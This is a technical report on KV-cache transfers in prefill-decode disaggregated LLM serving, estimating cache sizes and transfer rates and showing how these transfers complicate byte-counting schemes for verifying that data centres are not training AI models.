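# Telling KV-cache transfers in disaggregated inference apart from AI training traffic

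## Prefill, decode and the cache that moves between them

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Companies that offer these models to the public run them in data centers, on servers that typically hold eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. Each request goes through two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, and in decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Many operators now run the two phases on separate machines, which is called prefill–decode disaggregation. A large block of intermediate data, the KV cache, then has to cross the data center's network for each request.

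This traffic also matters for verifying agreements on AI. Some proposals rely on how much a data center's machines communicate to determine what it is doing. They assume that inference (running a finished model) involves little communication and that training (making a new one) involves a great deal.

### One request, from prompt to answer

The model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through them in order. Within each layer, the attention mechanism is the part that uses earlier tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, and the closer a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. A token's key and value don't depend on later tokens, so they stay the same as the text grows. Serving software therefore stores them in memory, in what is called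 the KV cache, instead of recomputing them for every new token.

When a user submits a 1,000-token report and asks for a summary, prefill processes all the tokens in parallel, writes their keys and values into the cache at every layer, and produces the first token of the summary. Decode then feeds that token back into the model. Each layer adds the token's key and value to the cache and compares its query with all the cached keys, and the model produces the second token. Decode repeats this process until the summary is complete.

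Each decode step reads the entire cache again. For a prompt of S tokens and T decode steps, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the total number of token positions read as T × S + T(T − 1)/2. With a 1,000-token prompt and 200 decode steps, the total is about 220,000. The cache has to be in the GPU's own memory to be read at this rate. If a different machine computed it, the practical option is to transfer it before decode starts.

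### Why operators separate the phases

Arithmetic limits prefill, and memory bandwidth limits decode. On every pass through the model, the GPU must load the weights (the model's learned numbers) from its main memory into its arithmetic units. In prefill, one load serves every token of the prompt, and for all but short prompts the multiplications take longer than the loading. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a single 512-token prompt was enough to occupy an A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, when the model had 13 billion parameters. A decode step loads about as much but produces only one token per request, so the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. Operators reduce this bandwidth limit by decoding many requests in one batch, so that a single load of the weights serves them all, but the GPU must still read a separate cache for each request.

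Prefill and decode slow each other down when they share a GPU. A long prompt that arrives in the middle of a decode batch delays everybody else's next token, and the decode work slows the new prompt. Users notice a longer wait for the first token and longer pauses between the tokens after that. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect with the same 13-billion-parameter model, prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 64. One GPU that did both jobs could accept about 1.6 requests per second before it missed its latency targets. A GPU that did only prefill managed 5.6, and one that did only decode managed 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU would thus handle 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, roughly twice the shared figure. This ideal calculation leaves out the overhead of moving the cache, but they argue that the overhead is insubstantial on modern clusters with careful placement.

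Separating prefill from decode also lets an operator size each pool of machines to its own load and buy different chips for each. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, cites NVIDIA's Rubin CPX as a chip designed for long prefills.

Chunked prefill is an alternative to disaggregation that cuts a long prompt into pieces and adds each piece to a decode batch, so no separate machines or transfers are necessary. Zhong and colleagues object that it reduces the interference without removing it, and that the GPU has to reload the cache of all earlier pieces for each new one. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), a paper from a project that routes requests among models, reports simulations in which the transfer overhead of disaggregation exceeded the gain for one class of workload. A data center can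 therefore serve a model without moving caches between machines, and this is probably the better choice for some workloads.

### From proposal to common practice

*Splitwise* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues) proposed splitting prefill and decode in November 2023, and *DistServe* followed in January 2024. Moonshot AI then described the full production system behind its chatbot Kimi.

In that system, described in *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), a central scheduler picks the prefill machines and a decode machine for each request. Many prompts begin alike because they share instructions or continue an earlier conversation, so the system keeps the cache for these beginnings in a store called the prefix cache. The prefill machines first check which work they can skip by reusing it. Two sample requests in Moonshot's published log arrived three seconds apart with 6,955 and 6,472 tokens,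 of which the first 6,144 were identical. With a prefix cache, the second request needs fresh computation for only 328 tokens. The prefill machines compute whatever is missing and send each layer's cache as soon as it is ready, while they compute later layers (layer-wise streaming). Once the decode machine has the whole cache, the request joins its next batch. Moonshot reports that the design let Kimi handle 75 percent more requests.

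*DistServe* instead uses a pull transfer, in which the decode machine fetches the cache after prefill has finished and when the decode machine has room for it. Until then, the cache stays in the prefill machine's memory.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, adopted the split at a larger scale. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the smallest prefill unit as 4 servers with 32 GPUs and the smallest decode unit as 40 servers with 320. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) later reported a decode unit of 144 GPUs, with prefill still at 32. The difference between the phases now affects model design too. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), all but a short final stretch of the prompt passes through only the first half of the layers during prefill, which nearly halves that phase's computation.

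Operators without engineering teams of that size can get disaggregation from open-source software. SGLang, a serving program, has supported it since at least May 2025, when LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described a 96-GPU deployment in which each server processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second. The team behind vLLM (2026), a comparable program, counts disaggregation among its main methods for serving AI agents, whose long sessions produce long prompts. *ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes disaggregated serving as common practice and two newer frameworks, NVIDIA's Dynamo and llm-d, as built around it.

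*Prefill-as-a-Service* goes further and calls it the standard architecture for large-scale serving. The paper was written by people who helped to spread the design and have an interest in saying so, but Lin and colleagues, who work at a university, reach nearly the same conclusion. Their two production examples are Kimi and DeepSeek-V3. The evidence that the large American laboratories also use the design is indirect. The software is available, and the savings apply to them as much as to anyone.

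### The networks in between

Network engineers call traffic between machines inside a data center east-west, and traffic with the outside world north-south. A user's prompt and the answer travel north-south, and are tiny because they are text. The cache travels east-west and can reach tens of gigabytes for a long prompt.

East-west traffic travels over two kinds of network. The scale-up network connects GPUs within a server or rack over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The scale-out network connects servers or racks, usually over InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, NVLink carries hundreds of gigabytes per second for each GPU, while scale-out links carry tens to hundreds for each endpoint.

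On the scale-out network, the cache normally moves by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. An ordinary transfer needs software running at both ends. llm-d's *Remote Direct Memory Access (RDMA) and Networking Configuration* describes a pull transfer, in which the decode machine reads the cache directly from the prefill GPU's memory and the prefill side takes no active part. The same document counts the transfer time toward the user's wait for the first token, so operators want it short. *SmartGen* (2026), which proposes sending only selected parts of the cache, treats the limited bandwidth of RDMA links as a bottleneck, and a worse one on rented cloud machines. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service*, the cache's need for bandwidth has kept prefill and decode inside one data center.

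### Training, and why a verifier counts bytes

Training uses the same two kinds of network. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software computes a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the error in the model's predictions. A large run splits the batch among many copies of the model, which must combine their gradients before they update their weights. This exchange is called gradient synchronization and normally happens once per step. When a single copy is too big for one machine, engineers divide its layers into consecutive groups (pipeline stages) and put each group on a different machine. Intermediate results (pipeline activations) then pass forward from stage to stage, and gradients of the same size pass back. To keep all the stages busy, engineers send the batch through in small portions called micro-batches.

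Suppose governments agree to stop large training runs but leave existing services alone. An inspector then has to tell the two apart, preferably without reading the operator's code or its customers' data. Counting bytes is about the easiest way to try. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype of such a check and estimate that simple monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering. The scheme groups accelerators into pods and measures or caps the traffic leaving each pod. The prototype's cap is about one megabyte per second.

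The check assumes that copies of a model must exchange gradients in training, but that machines work independently in inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that each inference machine takes in and outputs tokens, and that "neither the inputs nor the outputs depend on other nodes". To support this, they estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. A group of 72 GPUs that handles 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, at two bytes per token, exchanges about 1.4 megabytes per second with the rest of the world. They estimate roughly 100,000 times as much for training, and they found a gap of the same order on a two-server test cluster.

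The estimate counts only text. When prefill and decode run in different pods, the prefill pod sends the cache, which for Llama 3.1 405B is 504 kilobytes per token by the formula that Lin and colleagues use. That is about 250,000 times the two bytes in the estimate. The premise also fails on its own terms. As Zhong and colleagues point out, each side of a disaggregated service holds a complete copy of the model's weights. A cache transfer is therefore a message from one copy to another, and the decode machine cannot produce its answer without it.

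The experiments do not settle the matter either, because the text-serving test ran its model on a single server, so no cache had to move between machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list KV caching among the optimizations they did not consider. They presumably mean caches that machines share or send, since the vLLM software in their test keeps a cache in any case. They also call it a big unknown whether any production workloads break their assumption, and disaggregated serving looks like a good candidate.

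The premise could hold if the pod's boundary enclosed both phases, so that no cache crossed it. The deployment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* would then need a pod of at least 352 GPUs, nearly five times the 72 in the estimate. A larger pod would also let a cheater fit a larger training run inside it, where a cap on outside traffic has no effect.

If the boundary falls between prefill and decode, the verifier sees heavy traffic from a service that the agreement permits, and must determine whether its volume, timing and direction still distinguish it from training. The useful measure of volume is KV throughput, which is the size of a request's cache divided by its prefill time. This is the rate at which one running copy of the model produces cache to send. Timing might help because requests arrive when users send them, while training traffic follows the training steps. Direction can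 be measured by the direction ratio, which is bytes sent minus bytes received, divided by their sum. The ratio is +1 for a machine that only sends, −1 for one that only receives, and near 0 for a balanced exchange of gradients.

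## Which links carry the cache and where it can be measured

A cache can travel from the prefill GPU to the decode GPU over links inside a rack, over the data center's RDMA network, through memory that several servers share, or over Ethernet to another data center. An inspector has to know which route a service uses, because a measuring device records traffic only on the links it is installed on.

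### Inside a server or rack

NVLink is the fastest route. Ganjihal (2026), in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference*, estimates transfer times for a 1.3-gigabyte cache, which Llama 3 70B produces for a 4,000-token prompt. The transfer takes about 3 milliseconds over the NVLink of an H100 server, 52 over an RDMA card and 130 over ordinary Ethernet. Ganjihal calculated these times from published link speeds and cautiously assumed that overhead limits the RDMA card to 25 gigabytes per second. Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, measured 32.5 gigabytes per second over a link of the same nominal speed. At that rate, the RDMA transfer would take 40 milliseconds.

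Operators can send the cache over NVLink when the prefill and decode GPUs share a server, or a rack with NVLink throughout. NVIDIA promotes its 72-GPU GB200 rack and its Dynamo software together for disaggregated serving, and *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) found that such serving performs better when NVLink connects more GPUs. Even within one server, the transfer can delay the first token. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) reports a test of vLLM on a single AMD server, with four GPUs on prefill and four on decode, in which the transfer increased the wait for the first token by an average factor of 1.9.

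Two GPUs in the same server may also be unable to use the fast link between them. Many operators use Kubernetes, which runs each prefill or decode worker in its own isolated unit. (Kubernetes calls this unit a pod, which is unrelated to the pods of a verification scheme.) According to the August 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide*, workers in separate units cannot reach each other over NVLink. A direct copy requires a single process with access to both GPUs, and Kubernetes gives each unit access only to its own GPUs.

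The guide therefore calls for RDMA in production, even between workers on the same server. Without it, the software falls back to TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, and copies the cache through the processors' main memory. NVIDIA measured about 98 seconds to the first token with TCP on rented Amazon servers, and gives 200 to 500 milliseconds as the normal range with RDMA. On Amazon's network, the two workers must run on different servers because the network adapter doesn't handle transfers within one server correctly.

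llm-d gives a weaker condition for the direct copy, namely that both processes have access to both GPUs. The two documents still agree about standard Kubernetes deployments, where a cache may leave a server through one network card and come back in through another. An inspector thus can't infer the route from where the GPUs are. It also depends on software settings, which the operator can change.

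### Across the data center's network

Yoon and Yu describe a typical cluster in which every GPU has its own 400-gigabit RDMA card, while separate cards carry user requests, storage and management traffic. The prefill GPU's card sends the cache to a leaf switch, which connects nearby servers. If the decode GPU is attached to a different leaf switch, the cache passes through a spine switch to get there. Early systems copied the cache into the server's main memory before sending it. Newer cards read the GPU's memory directly, as Ding, Nishant and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference*.

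This is the normal route for a service that spans several racks, because the scheduler can then send a request to any decode machine with room. It needs no special network. *Beyond the Buzz* calculates that existing data center bandwidth is enough to keep cache transfers from becoming a bottleneck. Training uses the same network, so a verifier can't tell cache transfers from gradients by looking at the hardware.

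The transfer software isn't a reliable way to tell them apart either. Serving programs mostly use a dedicated library to move caches. vLLM can use NVIDIA's NIXL, and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving program, uses it by default according to NVIDIA's *KV Cache Transfer*. Moonshot's equivalent is the Mooncake Transfer Engine, which SGLang supports. Training software commonly uses another library, NCCL, to synchronize gradients, but NCCL can also send caches. In a test between two servers, UCCL's *Everything You Want to Know about KV Cache Transfer Engine* (2025) found NCCL's counterpart for AMD GPUs 30 to 50 percent slower than NIXL for messages of 256 kilobytes and 1 megabyte, and as fast or faster above 10 megabytes. UCCL develops a competing library, but this result doesn't favor it. An operator could therefore use the training library for serving with a modest loss of speed.

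RDMA packet headers show whether a machine is reading from another machine's memory or writing to it. NIXL's pull transfers are reads, but this is a weak clue because one setting in NVIDIA's guide makes the prefill side push the cache instead.

### Shared pools and other data centers

In some systems, the prefill machine writes the cache to a store and the decode machine reads it from there, so the cache never passes directly between them. If the store consists of ordinary server memory or disks, both the write and the read can cross the network. The cache then moves twice, but the store can also serve as a prefix cache.

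A few newer designs replace the network with CXL, a standard that lets several servers read and write a shared pool of memory much as they do their own. *SAC* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such a pool for sparse-attention models, in which each decode step uses only some of the cached tokens. The decode GPU fetches the 2,048 entries it needs at each layer and leaves the rest in the pool. On an eight-GPU server running DeepSeek-V3.2, this gave 2.1 times the throughput of a pool reached by RDMA, where the whole cache has to arrive before decode starts.

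One CXL switch in this design connects at most eight servers, and CXL's copper cables reach only a few meters, as Ding and colleagues at the chip company Marvell point out. They propose an optical version for 16 servers, which they tested by emulation and simulation. CXL is thus a route between neighboring machines, and probably still a rare one. It matters to a verifier because a cache sent this way doesn't pass through a network card or network switch. With sparse attention, the cache also moves in small pieces while the answer is being generated, so there is no single large transfer to look for.

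Caches can also travel between data centers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes a system that sends them over Ethernet, through a private connection between cloud networks or a dedicated line, because chips suited to prefill and chips suited to decode are often in different places. This is practical only for models with small caches, and even then the scheduler sends only long prompts to the remote site. In the case study, those were requests with more than 19,400 uncached tokens. They made up about half of all requests, and transferring their caches took an average of 13 gigabits per second in total. Moonshot calculated that rate from measured prefill times, so it doesn't show how a live service behaves.

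### Counters and flow records

Network cards keep running totals of the bytes they send and receive, and reading these totals is the easiest measurement available. The inspector needs the card's own hardware counters, because RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system and can be missing from its usual network statistics. The counters give the volume and direction of traffic for each card, with timing as fine as the interval between readings, but not its destination or content. They also leave out anything sent over NVLink or CXL.

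The inspector also has to trust the card's manufacturer and the operator, who administers the machine and could falsify the readings. Dynamo's dashboards give more detail, showing the bandwidth and delay of NIXL transfers specifically. But these figures come from the operator's serving software, and a hidden training job would not send data to it.

Many Ethernet switches can export flow records, which list the source, destination, size, and start and end times of each flow, or stream of packets. Switches often estimate the size from a sample of packets. The records don't identify a flow's purpose, because the usual form of RDMA over Ethernet gives all its traffic the same destination port number. One cache transfer can also appear as many small flows. According to llm-d, for example, UCCL's software splits traffic across up to 256 network paths. An inspector should therefore add up the records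 for each pair of machines.

A switch records only the traffic that passes through it, so records from the spine omit traffic between two servers on the same leaf switch. The operator owns the switches too, so this method requires much the same trust as the card counters. However, the inspector can compare the two. A false reading on one card would not match the switch at the other end of its cable unless the operator falsified both.

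Part of the network could also stop producing flow records if caches travel through an optical circuit switch, as Yoon and Yu propose. The switch steers light from one fiber to another without reading packets, so it would have no headers to record. The controller that sets up the circuits keeps a calendar of which prefill port connects to which decode port and for how long, and an inspector could ask for that instead.

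A similar log is possible on ordinary networks. Lin and colleagues note that the destination, size and start time of each transfer are fixed once prefill has finished the cache. An operator could declare every transfer as it begins, and the inspector could check the declarations against counts from equipment that the operator doesn't control.

### Optical taps

A passive optical tap is a piece of glass that diverts a small share of the light in a fiber, perhaps a tenth, to a second receiver, while the rest continues to its destination. It gives the verifier the raw packets, including their content, size, timing and addresses. The most detailed public assessment is Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026.

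Cankaya considers the links between spine and leaf switches the lowest practical place for taps within a group of servers. Below that level there are more links, many of them copper, and some of the optical links use a cheaper type of fiber that leaves too little signal strength to spare for a tap. Taps on the links between groups are easier, but they miss all traffic that stays inside a group, including a cache sent between two of its racks.

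The verifier cannot keep everything that passes these taps. For a group of 256 GPUs, Cankaya puts the capacity of the links to other groups at about 205 terabits per second. He proposes tapping every link and using an optical selector to connect the taps to a processor, one at a time and at random. With a sample of 0.01 percent, the processor handles about 20 gigabits per second. The operator can't predict which data the verifier will capture, and a slice of a KV cache or gradient is distinctive enough to check by repeating the declared computation. The operator would have to label each transfer with its job, type and layer so that the verifier knows where in the computation to look. This arrangement is good for catching false declarations about content but poor at measuring total volume, for which the verifier would still need counters.

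The equipment for one group would cost about $25,000, or 0.2 percent of the $12 million that Cankaya estimates for the group itself. Taps deeper in the network cost more, up to about 1.5 percent, mostly because the operator would have to replace optical parts that can't tolerate the loss of light. The estimates cover only materials, not the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the tap. The engineering is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Cankaya says that it is unresolved whether the diverted light is always strong enough to read, and that even a small loss on the main fiber would make links fail measurably more often.

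The verifier controls the processor behind the tap, and the operator puts a second tap on the processor's output, so neither side has to trust the other's chips completely. The operator can see every bit the verifier receives and check that nothing else leaked.

Copper links are the main gap in measurement. Electrical signals are harder to split than light, so either a copper tap has to receive the signal and retransmit it, or the switch has to copy it internally. Both options need the manufacturer's cooperation, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks use copper for NVLink, so optical taps can't capture a cache that stays on those links or the traffic of a training run that fits inside the rack. Cankaya expects the gap to grow and thinks a planned 576-GPU rack could by itself train a model at the frontier of early 2026.

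### The facility edge and encryption

The few fibers that leave the building are much easier to cover with taps. Cankaya estimates that user traffic for 256 GPUs is less than one gigabit per second. Even if traffic were a hundred times higher, taps for a 200,000-GPU facility would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the facility's price.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this position. It gives the verifier only a hash of each piece of traffic, which is a short code that changes if the data changes. The operator keeps the data and must produce it on request. The device covers the content, timing and volume of everything that enters or leaves, but not traffic between machines inside. A cache passes through it only if prefill and decode are in different data centers. The operator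 would then have to store enormous amounts of data or recompute each cache bit for bit, because a nearly identical copy has a different hash. The design assumes that the traffic consists mainly of requests and answers, which would be less true with remote prefill.

Encryption hides the text, the cache and any labels inside the packets from the verifier, but the number, size and timing of the packets stay visible, and usually their addresses do too. If the operator encrypts each cable separately, a tap may show only which two devices the cable joins, not the network addresses. Byte counters still work in either case.

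Most connections between AI chips are unencrypted today, according to Cankaya, although NVIDIA plans to encrypt more of them. When a connection is encrypted, the operator normally holds the keys and can hand them over after the session ends. The exception is a trusted execution environment, a hardware mode that keeps the keys from the operator as well, so nobody could decrypt the captured traffic later.

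It is less clear whether a tap at the edge would capture plain text or encrypted traffic. Cankaya writes in a note that providers usually decrypt user traffic before it reaches the data center, so it often arrives as plain text. But Cankaya and colleagues assume that it arrives encrypted, and place their device behind the gateway that decrypts it. Practice probably differs between companies, so a verifier would have to check each site.

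### One service in one rack and in two

Suppose a company serves Llama 3 70B from a 72-GPU rack, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 200. Yoon and Yu put the cache at 320 kibibytes per token, so each prompt produces a cache of 1.34 gigabytes. The prompt is about 16 kilobytes of text. The answer takes about 50 kilobytes, because Cankaya estimates that a streaming service wraps each token in some 250 bytes of formatting. A monitor counts all the bytes on the cables that cross the rack's boundary. The company can keep prefill and decode in this rack or move decode to a second one.

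| Layout | Into the rack, per request | Out of the rack, per request |
|---|---|---|
| One rack, cache over NVLink | 16 KB | 50 KB |
| One rack, cache over RDMA and a leaf switch outside the rack | 1.34 GB | 1.34 GB |
| Two racks: prefill rack | 16 KB | 1.34 GB |
| Two racks: decode rack | 1.34 GB | 50 KB |

At ten requests per second, the NVLink layout moves about 0.66 megabytes per second across the boundary, which would fit under the cap of roughly one megabyte per second in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype. In the two-rack layout, with the same model and customers, the prefill rack alone sends 13.4 gigabytes per second, about 20,000 times as much.

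The second row shows a layout that is easy to overlook. Prefill and decode share a rack but run in separate Kubernetes units, so the cache goes out to the leaf switch and back. The monitor counts the same amount in both directions, which makes this layout look more like a gradient exchange than the other two do. Optical taps between leaf and spine would miss this traffic if both network cards use the same leaf switch, and they would record the two-rack transfer only if the racks use different leaf switches.

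## How many bytes a prefill node sends

The prefill rack in the Llama 3 70B example sends 13.4 gigabytes of cache for every ten requests. With other models and prompts, a rack could send from about ten megabytes to more than 200 gigabytes for ten requests. A verifier who knows the model's design and the length of the prompts can calculate the size of each cache. To calculate the transfer rate, the verifier also needs to know the prefill time and how the operator reuses old caches.

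### The size of one cache

Each layer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads. A head that has its own keys and values is a KV head, and the length of each key or value is the head dimension. In standard attention, one token therefore adds this many bytes to the cache:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and normally stores each number in two bytes. Its cache therefore takes 327,680 bytes per token, or 320 kibibytes (KiB, units of 1,024 bytes). A 64K-token prompt (65,536 tokens) produces a cache of about 21 gigabytes.

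Llama 3.1 405B differs only in having 126 layers, so it needs 504 KiB per token. It has almost six times as many parameters as the 70B model, but its cache is only 1.6 times as large. A prompt of 100,000 tokens produces about 52 gigabytes. Lin and colleagues give this as 48 GB, but that figure is in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7 percent larger than gigabytes. Papers on serving often mix the two. Network speeds also need converting, because they are given in bits and a byte is eight bits.

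The formula gives the total for a request, but as Li and colleagues point out, it doesn't account for how the software divides the cache among GPUs or for the overhead of managing it in fixed-size blocks. An operator who splits each layer of the 70B model across four GPUs usually puts two of the eight KV heads on each. Each GPU's network card then sends 80 KiB per token, so an inspector who reads only one card's counter sees a quarter of the traffic.

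### Attention designs with smaller caches

The Llama models have only eight KV heads because they use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values, so sharing shrinks the cache in proportion to the number of query heads that share each set. Every token still adds to the cache at every layer.

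DeepSeek uses latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token and layer and reconstructs the keys and values of all heads from it. Zhang's *Disaggregated Architecture for LLM Inference* splits DeepSeek-R1's cache for a 4K-token prompt into 61 layers, with 32 blocks of 144 KiB per layer, which adds up to 288 megabytes, or about 69 KiB per token. DeepSeek-R1 has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, but its cache per token is less than a quarter of the size.

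Sarbakysh and Moskvin also used DeepSeek-R1 for their estimate, but they counted two bytes per token, and the model's KV cache is about 35,000 times as large per token. For a service that mostly processes prompts, counting the cache would close most of their 100,000-fold gap between inference and training.

Sparse attention, in which each decode step uses only some of the cached tokens, reduces computation more than it reduces the size of the cache. Nobody knows during prefill which tokens later steps will select, so the prefill machine normally sends the whole cache. Prefill also becomes faster, so the machine sends the same number of bytes in less time.

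A sliding-window attention layer attends only to the most recent tokens and discards older keys and values, so its cache stops growing once the prompt is longer than the window. Developers usually combine such layers with a few full-attention layers so that the model can still use distant text. Gemma 4 31B, for example, has 50 layers with a window of 1,024 tokens and 10 layers with full attention. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the cache size as a fixed 839 megabytes for the sliding-window layers and 80 KiB per token for the full-attention layers. A 64K-token prompt therefore produces 6.2 gigabytes of cache, compared with about 59 gigabytes if all 60 layers kept every token.

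Linear attention replaces the stored keys and values with a fixed-size summary that the layer updates at each token. Here too, developers keep some full-attention layers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* lists cache sizes for an internal trillion-parameter Moonshot model with three linear layers for every latent-attention layer. The cache is 191 mebibytes (MiB) for 1K tokens, 309 for 8K, 701 for 32K and 2,316 for 128K. These sizes fit a fixed part of about 175 MiB plus about 17 KiB per token, so the fixed part is nearly all of what the prefill machine sends for a short prompt.

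DeepSeek's newest models also shrink the cache by merging the entries of several tokens into one, a method described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the smaller one needs 7 percent. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) also shares one cache among several layers and stores the cache's numbers in four bits. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the figure for the smaller V4 model and 1/437 of the figure for DeepSeek's first model. A million-token prompt produces 890 megabytes, which is less than Llama 3 70B produces for 4,096 tokens.

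| Model | Type of attention | Added per token | Cache for 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 504 KiB | 33.8 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Grouped-query | 320 KiB | 21.5 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | Sliding-window, some full | 80 KiB | 6.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Latent | 69 KiB | 4.6 GB |
| Moonshot's internal model | Linear, some latent | about 17 KiB | 1.3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed, shared between layers | 890 bytes | 58 MB |

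The last row leaves out the model's sliding-window cache, which has a fixed maximum size. The largest cache in the table is nearly 600 times the smallest. A verifier can look up these numbers for open models, but for a closed model the operator would have to disclose the architecture.

### From size to rate

For *Prefill-as-a-Service*, Moonshot measured KV throughput (cache size divided by prefill time) for six open models, each running on eight H200 GPUs. The results are in gigabits per second (Gbps).

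| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5-397B | MiMo-V2-Flash | Kimi Linear | Ring-2.5-1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 4.94 | 4.12 | 4.13 | 0.82 | 1.19 | 7.27 |
| 8K | 32.87 | 22.42 | 6.28 | 2.85 | 2.29 | 4.47 |
| 32K | 59.93 | 33.35 | 8.25 | 4.66 | 3.87 | 2.59 |
| 128K | 47.82 | 21.50 | 7.47 | 4.71 | 4.88 | 1.46 |

MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B use grouped-query attention in every layer. The other four models mix full attention with sliding-window layers (MiMo-V2-Flash) or linear layers. At 32K tokens, a prefill node running MiniMax-M2.5 sends 23 times as many bytes per second as one running Ring-2.5-1T, although Ring has more than four times as many parameters. Ring has one latent-attention layer for every seven linear ones, and Moonshot estimates that this design makes its cache about 36 times smaller than it would be with grouped-query attention. Larger models also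 tend to take longer to run prefill, which lowers the rate further.

For the two grouped-query models, the rate rises with prompt length and then falls. A very short prompt doesn't keep eight GPUs busy, so prefill takes longer than expected for the amount of text. With very long prompts, the work of comparing every token with all earlier ones grows roughly with the square of the length, while the cache grows only in proportion to the length. Ring's rate falls from the start, probably because even a 1K-token prompt requires sending the full fixed-size summary of every linear layer.

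Multiplying the rate per copy by the number of running copies gives the rate for a whole cluster. With 512 H200s running 64 copies for prefill, MiniMax-M2.5 would send 3.8 terabits per second at 32K tokens, and Ring about 170 gigabits. These rates are for machines that are always busy. A cluster that is idle half the time, waiting for requests, sends half as much on average.

Faster chips also raise the rates, because they shorten prefill while the cache stays the same size. In *SmartGen*'s tests, an A100 prefilled 60,000 tokens up to 1.9 times as fast as an L20, a cheaper data-center GPU. Chips built for prefill will presumably raise the rates further, and a verifier who had set a threshold from measurements on H200s would then have to revise it.

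KV throughput also equals the bytes per token times the number of tokens prefilled per second, which operators usually record. Each server in LMSYS's DeepSeek deployment processed 52,300 input tokens per second, which at DeepSeek-R1's cache size per token comes to 3.7 gigabytes per second, or 29 Gbps. That is close to Qwen3-235B's rate at 32K tokens, even though DeepSeek-R1's cache is much smaller per token, because the servers process prompts so quickly.

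At the same number of tokens per second, each server running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would send about 47 megabytes per second. This estimate is rough because the token rate comes from a different model. The true rate could well be higher, since V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion of its parameters per token during prefill. Even 47 megabytes per second is far above the cap of roughly one megabyte per second in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype. The lowest rate in Moonshot's table, 0.82 Gbps, is about 100 times the cap.

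Moonshot's internal model is also at the low end, at 3.19 Gbps per copy for 32K-token prompts and 2.62 Gbps for 128K. This is why the company calculated that sending caches between data centers would take only 13 Gbps. The remote site has 32 H200s, enough for four copies, and its prompts average about 44,000 tokens under Moonshot's assumed length distribution. Four copies of MiniMax-M2.5 would need about 240 Gbps for 32K-token prompts, more than twice the capacity of the 100 Gbps link between the sites.

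### Prefix caches and agent contexts

All these rates assume that the prefill machine computes everything it sends. With a prefix cache, it computes only the new part of a prompt, and what it must send depends on what the decode machine already holds.

If the decode machine still has the cache for the beginning of the prompt, only the new part needs to cross the network. Moonshot's plan does this between data centers, using software that records where every stored cache is. Reusing the cache can make transfers much smaller, since *SmartGen* cites reports that 60 to 90 percent of the prompt is already in the prefix cache in various long-context uses.

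If the decode machine doesn't have the beginning of the context, the prefill side has to send the whole cache after computing only a small part of it. This matters most for coding agents. An agent runs a tool, such as a test program, adds the result to a long context and asks the model to continue. SyFI's *TraceLab* (2026) records one research group's everyday use of such agents. Among the steps that fit in Llama 3.1 70B's window of 128K tokens, Yoon and Yu found a median context of 66,700 tokens, of which only 1,100 were new. They also cite a median context of 88,800 tokens in a set of Claude Code sessions and a median prompt of 68,000 tokens in GitHub Copilot.

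Yoon and Yu call a step a migrated turn when it goes to a decode machine that lacks the earlier cache. For Llama 3.1 70B, a context of the median length takes up about 22 gigabytes. If the decode machine had kept the earlier cache, the prefill side would have sent about 360 megabytes, one sixtieth as much. The median prefill lasts only 176 milliseconds on four H100 GPUs, so sending the full 22 gigabytes in that time requires about 31 gigabytes per second from each GPU. Yoon and Yu put the median over all migrated turns at 28.6 gigabytes per second per GPU, or 229 Gbps. The highest rate for MiniMax-M2.5 in Moonshot's table is only 7.5 Gbps per GPU.

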